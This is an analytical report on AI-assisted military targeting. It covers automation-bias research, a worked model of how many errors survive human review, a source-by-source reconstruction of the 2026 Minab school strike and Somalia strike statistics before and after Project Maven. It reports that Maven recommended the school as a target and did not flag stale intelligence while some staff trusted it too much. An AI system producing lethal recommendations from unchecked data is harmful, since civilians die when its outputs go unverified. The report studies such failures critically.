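Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude from a recent review that measures that make people verify the output for themselves work best. They also find that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Lightly trained operators most need explanations, but they may also be the most likely to be misled by bad ones.

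The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that observed participants in realistic simulations involving lethal force. The results suggest that people may sometimes give an AI's data no weight, although researchers generally assume that they give it at least some. This matters for protective scripts too, because a script that compares a list with the no-strike list can't prevent harm if the operator ignores its warnings.

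### Checking code that an AI wrote

Reviewing a script is harder than checking an answer about a picture of an aircraft, because the picture contains what the reviewer needs to judge the answer. A script may look sensible until someone thinks of an input that breaks it, and a novice may not know which inputs to try.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022) describes an early experiment at Stanford University in which 47 people did programming tasks that involved security. Those who could use an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who could not, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote more secure code.

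The assistant in that experiment ran on an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Current models write much safer code, so the number of faults is out of date. The mismatch between people's confidence and the code's quality may have persisted, because it depends on the person as well as the model.

Researchers have more recently studied whether people who use AI learn enough to check it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), which is close to what a reviewer does. The assisted group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

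People who asked the assistant to explain things, or asked it questions about the concepts, tended to learn more than those who had it write everything. This is more encouraging for operators who have time to ask questions than for those who need a list before a meeting.

The quiz tested a new skill soon after the tasks, so it cannot show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or that the gap would last. The participants also knew how to program, which an operator may not. Such an operator is more likely never to learn to check code than to lose that skill, since the AI lets her produce working scripts from the first day. An experiment in which soldiers had to find a wrong date rule in an AI-written filter would be cheap to run, but nobody seems to have published one.

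### What officers say they trust

Surveys of officers measure attitudes, so they are better evidence about the approver than about the operator. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Students there are mostly experienced, mid-career officers, and some will become generals and admirals.

Lushenko (2023) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on officers who read about AI used for battlefield or strategic decisions, with either a human or a machine in charge of oversight, and rated their trust and support from one to five. A comparison group read a description that specified neither. Trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the comparison group when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5 per cent lower when a human did.

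Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Their support was about 6.5 per cent higher than the comparison group's support for AI in general. Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to accept ways of fighting that go against their own preferences. They may also have reasoned that an enemy with faster machines would be worse. He surveyed officers available to him at two colleges, so the percentages do not describe the whole US military.

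Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a more detailed experiment from the same month. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems, whose features the survey combined at random to isolate the effect of each one. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with humans. It was 0.59 for systems of moderate precision and 0.70 for the most precise. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, with average trust falling to 0.47 for the systems that killed the most civilians.

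One officer wrote that for strike systems without an accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. This fairly reflects their answers, but the survey specified how precise each system was and how many civilians it would kill. An approver seldom has either number for the target list she is reviewing. The survey also measured considered opinions, and a person can sincerely hold a cautious opinion and still approve the fortieth target of the hour without much thought.

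Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. A targeting script looks like intelligence or office work, so officers may give it the greater trust even though its output can lead to a strike. If human control makes officers trust a system more, an approver may also trust a list because an operator has reviewed it, but the value of that review depends on the share of errors the operator catches.

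### How many errors get through

Suppose a list contains N items, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones. The number of errors that survive is

N × e × (1 − d).

A list of 1,000 items with a 2 per cent error rate contains 20 errors before review. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 4 remain, and if they catch only half, 10 remain.

| Items | Share wrong | Errors at the start | Share caught | Errors that survive |
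|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 60% | 4 |

The three quantities affect one another. If software triples the length of the list and the same staff review it, they have a third of the time for each item and will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. The list in the table's third row is three times as long as in the first, but more than seven times as many errors survive review. An officer who spends 45 seconds on each target may be working fast enough to miss more errors.

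The last row shows what can happen when the tool improves. It makes half as many mistakes as in the first row, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 60 per cent of them. Four errors still remain, so the better tool has saved work without making the list safer. If the reviewers had stayed just as alert, two errors would have remained.

When AI produces more targets, more errors get through even if people check each target just as carefully. To illustrate how AI could speed up targeting, Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If 2 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, they would miss one wrong target every two and a half years in the slower process and 73 a year in the faster one. The error rate per target is the same, and some of the wrong targets might never be struck, but the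 faster process would still put more people at risk.

Reviewers also reject correct items. If they catch 16 of the 20 errors in a list of 1,000 items and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones, 49 of their 65 objections are mistaken. Colleagues who find that three in four objections are mistaken may stop listening to reviewers, even careful ones, so commanders have a reason to measure false alarms as well as missed errors.

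The formula gives an average, which can hide how a script fails. If a list contains 20 unrelated mistakes, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent will usually leave about four. But one faulty rule can cause all 20, and a reviewer may then either notice the rule and remove every error or miss it and leave them all. If reviewers notice the rule four times out of five, the average is still four errors per list, but four lists have no errors and the fifth has 20 wrong targets.

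How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people miss errors independently. If they do, and each catches 80 per cent of 20 errors, the first will miss four on average and the second will miss fewer than one of those four. If they tend to miss the same errors, more will remain.

Suppose instead that half of the 20 errors look right on the screen because the data behind them are wrong. A record with a false date of last inspection is an example. Each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the ten visible errors and none of the hidden ones. The first leaves 12 errors, and the second reduces that to 10.4. A third would bring it to about 10.1. In general, if h is the share of errors hidden from everyone, c the chance that a reviewer catches a visible one, and k the number of reviewers, the number that survive is

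N × e × [h + (1 − h)(1 − c)ᵏ].

Adding reviewers never brings the result below N × e × h. Even for the visible errors, the calculation overestimates how many are caught if the second reviewer checks less carefully because the first has already signed. If both reviewers learned the job with the same tool, they may also miss the errors it misses. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked on a classification task with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away, and these errors did not decline as they continued without it.

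A second reviewer can lower h by starting from different evidence. She could open the original records instead of the sorted list, or look at a recent image of the site before reading what the file calls it. If that exposed six of the ten hidden errors, it would remove more mistakes than any number of extra people reading the same screen.

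## What the investigations of the Minab school strike found

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school for roughly a decade. Nothing in that record would have given a reviewer reason to object, but a close look at a recent satellite photograph would probably have revealed the playground.

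The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, from satellite images and video, and from human rights groups and a UN mission. None of these accounts mentions a targeting script or cites inexperienced staff as a cause. The strike is nevertheless the best-documented case of an out-of-date target record getting past every check at a headquarters that used Maven.

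### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the Associated Press pieced the morning together from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. State media announced at 10.15 that schools nationwide would close.

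Accounts differ on when the missiles hit. The provincial governor put it at about 10.45. A father told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting outside the door when the explosions began (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*). UN investigators give a range of 10.30 to 11.30, which allows for both times (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026).

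Those investigators belong to a fact-finding mission on Iran that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. They found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and children then moved upstairs, where the second killed many of them. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, which belongs to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school and 12 other structures in the compound.

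The weapon was almost certainly a Tomahawk cruise missile, which the United States has but Israel and Iran do not. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next to the school on the day of the strike. The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the mistake must lie in the choice of target or the information behind it. This finding does not show that the people who aimed the missiles knew the building was a school.

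### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from 108 to 175. According to a Minab resident who spoke to the Associated Press, doctors at the local hospital estimated that evening that they had at least 108 bodies and thought the real number was higher. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards. By 11 March the New York Times and the Washington Post were reporting at least 175, which they attributed to Iranian officials and state media.

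More detailed counts fall in between. According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the toll at 156, with 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. (These add up to 155, so the list probably omits someone.) Amnesty International also gives 156. Airwars spent months checking open sources and identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American reports of 120 or 123 deaths count only the children.

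The Airwars figure is the most reliable minimum because every death it counts is matched to a name. The true number may be somewhat higher, since the explosions left many remains unrecognisable. Iran's government has an interest in keeping the figure of 168. Its negotiators named their team "Minab 168", and Iran's footballers wore the number on their jackets at the World Cup.

### How a school stayed on the target list

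The school building was once part of the naval base. Satellite images show a fence going up between it and the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were added, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a colourful school website that anyone could have found.

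The official record of the Minab site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, maintains a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry. Updating it may not have seemed urgent to either, because the DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, which became a top priority once the war began.

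An analyst noticed the change and, in 2019, recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times article that appears to be Bloomberg's June report. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among the agencies. The two accounts support each other, though they may come from the same few officials.

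At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. There are probably other records like the one for Minab, but nobody has published a count.

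The DIA's data reached Central Command with a code that marked the school building as a military target, and officers there used it to create the coordinates for the strike. The accounts are less clear about what kind of target the building was thought to be. One person told the Washington Post that it appeared as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the military had confused the two. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes reports them, said the records labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. These accounts could all describe one entry, or some of the early ones could be wrong.

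It is also uncertain how long the site had been on the target list. The United States had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official said they would be surprised if this site was not already among them. But analysts added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Washington Post could not establish whether the school was one of these additions.

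### The review before the strike

Officers at Central Command were responsible for checking the data the DIA sent them and, when it was old, updating it with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The people who briefed the New York Times in March did not know why this process had failed.

Former military officials describe how the review normally works in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). People look at each planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they request a closer check, and software compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Semafor's sources could not say whether anybody requested this check for Minab. A reviewer who saw only the current picture and the label "naval facility" might not have found anything odd.

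Old imagery is a weaker explanation for the strike than it first appears. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found a commercial satellite image from 2018 that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the military's own images may have shown a school. Newer images would have given reviewers another chance to notice, but someone would still have had to check them against the label.

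Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered formal vetting, which US doctrine left optional at least until 2024. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. Three people who know the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and size of the operation.

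CNN reported a more serious failure. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relates that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders ignored warnings in important databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it led directly to the strike. Both this account and the story of the lost note could be true, because commanders could have seen a warning that a record was old without ever hearing of the note that the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, connecting the databases would have solved only part of the problem.

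Israel's military said that Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" preparing their target lists. By 11 March they had hit about 8,900 targets, 5,500 by the American count and 3,400 by the Israeli one. Even 9,000 hours would have averaged only about an hour per target, including the time needed to find it. Some targets surely got far more time than that, which would have left less than an hour for others.

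### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff whose job was to prevent this kind of harm. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022, had been updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who led the center's civilian harm assessments, says the cuts stopped that work. ProPublica reports that Bryant lost his job in the cuts in spring 2025.

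According to Bloomberg's September investigation, whose figures Erfan repeats, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

The cuts cannot explain how the error began, but they plausibly removed a later chance to catch it. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, three years before Congress ordered the centre, and Bryant told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The centre had been open for some time without finding the school. Ten specialists could not have examined more than 1,000 first-day targets in depth, but they might well have started with buildings beside a playground, which one person could hardly have done.

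### What Maven is reported to have done

In March, officials said investigators had looked at whether AI models, "data crunching programs" or other technical means caused the mistake. The officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and described the mistake as a common kind of human error. The New York Times added that Claude "does not directly create targets" but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, by contrast, cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

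Semafor's sources blamed the mistake on the many people who study intelligence and satellite photographs to build target lists, and Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make it. Software at the time mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that planners had probably chosen long before.

Six months later, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, EconoTimes reports. They said Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some of these staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

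Erfan, who writes an openly anti-Trump newsletter, describes an unreleased review whose participants named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. His headline makes the broader claim that the Pentagon blames AI. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

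The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The record was wrong before Maven used it. If Maven recommended the site because the official database listed it as military, the software repeated an existing human error. Albergotti described what a well-designed AI check could have noticed, while Bloomberg's sources described what Maven did. The sources' account weakens any claim that having AI in the process was enough to protect the school.

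Overreliance is harder to assess. If staff did not check the target because they wrongly believed the software did, the mistake would be a clear example of automation bias outside the laboratory. But no published account gives the number of staff who believed this or establishes that any of them handled the Minab target. It is also unclear what they would have done otherwise, since they may have had no time to examine the site with or without Maven.

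Human control over the final decision is less disputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that people "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same post, said in October that he believed a person made the decision in Minab. The name of the officer who approved the strike and the information that officer had are not public.

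### Scripts and inexperienced staff

The "data crunching programs" mentioned in the New York Times report could include scripts, but the officials did not say that anyone had used one on this target. The strike can be explained without one, because the error in Minab was already in the official database. Even an error-free script that selected military sites from that database would have returned the school. In the invented case of the blank dates, by contrast, a wrong rule made old records look current. A script that flagged sites with old records for review might have helped in Minab.

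The accounts contain almost nothing about the training of the people involved. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. Both remarks suggest a shortage of experienced staff. However, the one analyst whose work is known got the answer right, and neither remark shows that a beginner handled the Minab record.

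### The UN mission and Washington's response

The UN mission's report, published on 17 September, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. (EconoTimes quotes a different offence, attacking a civilian object.) According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the United States had acted with "recklessness" and called the failure to recognise the school "beyond mere negligence".

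The mission's evidence is strongest on what happened in Minab. It used satellite images, video, photographs and munitions analysis, and its conclusion that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at fits the physical damage. It had less evidence about what happened inside Central Command. The investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. The passage Anzalone quotes about the cause relies on civil society organisations, which thought the most likely explanation was failures of verification, including outdated intelligence. The mission therefore adds little independent evidence about the databases or Maven.

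Other groups had reached similar conclusions earlier. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary American findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Amnesty International thought the evidence pointed to a failure to take feasible precautions.

Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House said the Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and that the State Department gave the report no credibility. Neither response, as the agency quotes them, addressed the missile or the building. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough. In late June he said again, "I don't think it was us", and said he had not read the Pentagon's report. Cooper came closest to an official acknowledgement when he testified in May that the incident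 "correlated" with a US attack.

| Account | Date in 2026 | Main cause | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials briefed on the inquiry, in The New York Times | March | Outdated DIA data that nobody double-checked | Unlikely to be the cause |
| Semafor's sources, in Albergotti | March | Analysts missed changes in images and public information | Not to blame; might have caught the error |
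| Bloomberg, as The Decoder retells it | June | A 2019 note in a tool with no link to the target database | A possible remedy |
| CNN, as The Jerusalem Post retells it | By July | Commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence | Not mentioned |
| Bloomberg, as Erfan and EconoTimes retell it | September | Old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much |
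| UN mission, as Anzalone reports it | September | Reckless failure to verify the target | Not mentioned |
| Admiral Cooper | March and May | None given; the incident "correlated" with a US attack | AI sifts data, and people make the final decisions |

### The unpublished inquiry

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command took over the formal investigation, interviewed people involved and sent the findings in April to Central Command, which was still reviewing them in July. A defence official told CNN that the delay came from a need to look further into the causes, which included layers of mistakes going back years.

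Analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a normal step in which the DIA reviews all the available intelligence. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another pointed to the previous year, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. CNN's sources also said Central Command had restricted the interviews to a few officers. If so, commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

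In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release its findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Shortly before, Hegseth had said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In October, Representative Jason Crow asked him for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The Pentagon had still not published a report by early December, after the elections. By contrast, it took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

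### More AI as a remedy

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. The article, which seems to draw on Bloomberg, does not detail the new rules.

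This case is a good argument for such checks. The school had a website, a listing in an Iranian business directory and a playground visible in satellite images. A program that compared every target with public maps and directories could have searched thousands of records in the time an analyst needs for a few, and would not have skipped records that looked dull. Unlike another officer reading the same database entry, it would have had a fair chance of exposing the mistake.

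The new checks still depend on people to act on the results. Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so the wrong entry may remain for the next office that uses it. If commanders did ignore warnings about old intelligence in February, they could ignore Maven's warnings too. False alarms would make that more likely, and they also take time. Checking fifty of them at half an hour each would take 25 hours, which staff could spare in the weeks before a war but would struggle to on its first day.

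The remedy could also strengthen the habit it is meant to correct. Some staff reportedly assumed that the old Maven checked for stale intelligence. Now that Maven does check, more staff will assume it, with better reason, and they may look less carefully at the targets it doesn't flag. Some of those will be schools without websites, or buildings that changed hands last month. An enemy could also list a barracks online as a clinic, although the resulting mistake would be to spare the barracks.

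Shanahan told Semafor that future training must find the right balance between humans and machines, and told the Washington Post that anybody who expects AI to "magically solve the fog and friction of war is lying to you". These views are compatible, because an automated search for signs of civilian use seems well worth having, provided that somebody has the time and authority to remove a target when such signs are found.

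Central Command could test the new version on the target list from 27 February. Minab alone would be a poor test, since the developers know the answer. The test would need a larger set of sites whose use had changed, mixed with real bases, and would have to count both missed schools and false alarms. No such results are public. Palantir's decision to add the checks does not settle whether the old version was at fault, because a company may improve a product after an accident it did not cause.

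### What one strike can prove

The Minab strike proves that an old record can survive years of reviews and lead to an attack on a school, even when the correct information is in the military's own files and on the open web. Anyone who argues that the existing human checks are enough has to account for this. One mistake among the 5,500 targets that Central Command had hit by 11 March would be an error rate of about 0.02 per cent, but the true rate is unknown because nobody has published an audit of the other targets. An attack on a school full of children draws investigators from around the world, but other mistakes, such as hitting a wrongly labelled warehouse, may never be investigated.

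One strike also cannot show whether targeting with AI is safer than targeting without it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. Much the same failure happened without Maven or a language model, so the Minab strike could plausibly have happened without them too, but this does not show that they made no difference.

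The causes are also hard to separate. The school might have been spared if two databases had been linked, the label had been newer, a civilian-harm specialist had had time to review the target, or a commander had waited. All of these safeguards were missing, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most. The Pentagon could find out through an audit that compared the records of a few hundred randomly chosen targets it struck with images from the week of each attack. This would show how many records were out of date and whether mistakes were more common among targets that Maven had recommended.

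## What strike records and testimony from several wars show

An audit of American strikes on Iran would have many to sample from. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military fact sheets and statements that Defense One (2026) gathered. US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), named after the American campaign, gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day of the war. Most other evidence on AI and civilian harm comes from Somalia, Syria, Iraq and Gaza.

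### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) finds that the first days of the Iran war had more targets per day than any American or Israeli campaign in recent decades. Israel's bombing of Gaza in October 2023 began at about half that pace.

The first day of the Iran strikes is weaker evidence of AI's influence than it looks, because a force with enough aircraft and missiles can hit 1,000 prepared targets in a day whatever software it uses. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters on 2 March that the campaign followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets, as IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports. The pilots were working from Central Command's long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, and the pace eased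 after the first day.

AI may have mattered more for targets nobody had prepared. Caine said that about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning that units found and struck them in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is an average of more than 100 a day for over five weeks. Doctrine allows the checks on such targets to shrink to a single step, and a sorting tool would save the most time on them.

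All these totals come from the government that did the bombing. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) breaks the 13,000 down into command sites, air defences, drone sites and other categories, but these add up to only about 7,500. The other 5,500 or so have no published description.

Outsiders have confirmed very little of the US military's target count. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets. For nearly the same period, Bloomberg's *Iranian Retaliation Widens as Conflict Escalates Across Gulf* (2026) found 218 hits by US forces in the data of ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts, or fewer than four for every 100 targets. Both figures could be right, since one ACLED record may cover a raid on many targets, and few people live close enough to remote missile sites to witness a strike. ACLED also attributes 1,661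 hits to Israel, about half of what its military had claimed by 11 March, so some of the hits attributed to Israel may have been American.

Civilian deaths are just as hard to connect to AI. CIVIC's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a brief by three monitoring groups, reports at least 1,443 civilian deaths, including 217 children, from American and Israeli air strikes up to 23 March. Dividing the deaths by the number of targets would not give an American error rate, because Israeli bombs caused some of the deaths and a strike on a lawful target can also kill civilians.

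Iran does not offer an obvious comparison group either. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, goes further and says Maven was behind almost all of 13,500 American strikes. If that is right, there are hardly any strikes without AI to compare with the rest.

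### Somalia before and after Maven

Strike records for Somalia do cover a period without AI. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, and Project Maven's image recognition arrived at an airbase used by American special forces in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published the article in November 2026 together with Airwars, whose own version is titled *Maven's dawn*. The counts below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts by division.

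| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by about half |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

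The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. If the fractions in the last row represent about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a gap that wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed. A single strike on a crowded building could also change the average number of deaths a lot.

Shabibi acknowledges that several other things changed at about the same time. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk of each one, even without software.

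The designation came in the spring of 2017, about eight months before Maven, so the looser rules already applied during part of the "before" period. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in Somalia in 2017 after the designation, more than half of the 64 that Airwars has for the full two years, although the two groups may count differently. Strikes were therefore already becoming more frequent before Maven. Comparing only those eight months with the period after December would be somewhat better, because the looser rules applied throughout, but it would leave very few incidents.

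Later years also suggest that presidents influenced the number of strikes more than software did. The journalist Dave DeCamp, quoted by Common Dreams, counts 63 American strikes in Somalia in 2019, under Donald Trump, but 51 in Joe Biden's four years. In *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), he reports 106 so far that year, with Trump back in office. If the military kept using Maven in Somalia under Biden, the software did not keep the number of strikes high.

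Maven reached the war in Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, shortly after the end of the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, which killed very large numbers of civilians. A before-and-after comparison there would probably show fewer deaths from American strikes, but it would be just as wrong to credit Maven with the drop.

The totals also seem inconsistent. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the Airwars minimum for a longer period that includes those years. In 2020 Airwars estimated 71 to 139 civilian deaths from US actions in Somalia since 2007, and the more recent range that Common Dreams cites begins at 92. The study may include incidents that Airwars leaves out of its headline range because the evidence is weaker.

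The headline is literally true, since deaths rose after Maven arrived, but readers will easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. Shabibi makes a narrower but stronger claim that these records contain no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. He writes that, with so little disclosure, it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large sample.

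Information about the software's accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Somalia was not new terrain, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. That could mean that people tested the software less carefully there, but it doesn't establish the result of any one strike.

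### The car at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

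The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

The image detector seems to have worked. It searched for vehicles and found one, so an accuracy test would score the detection as correct. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was deciding that the people inside were a threat. Better image recognition would not have prevented that mistake, and a less sensitive detector might have missed the car, allowing it to get home.

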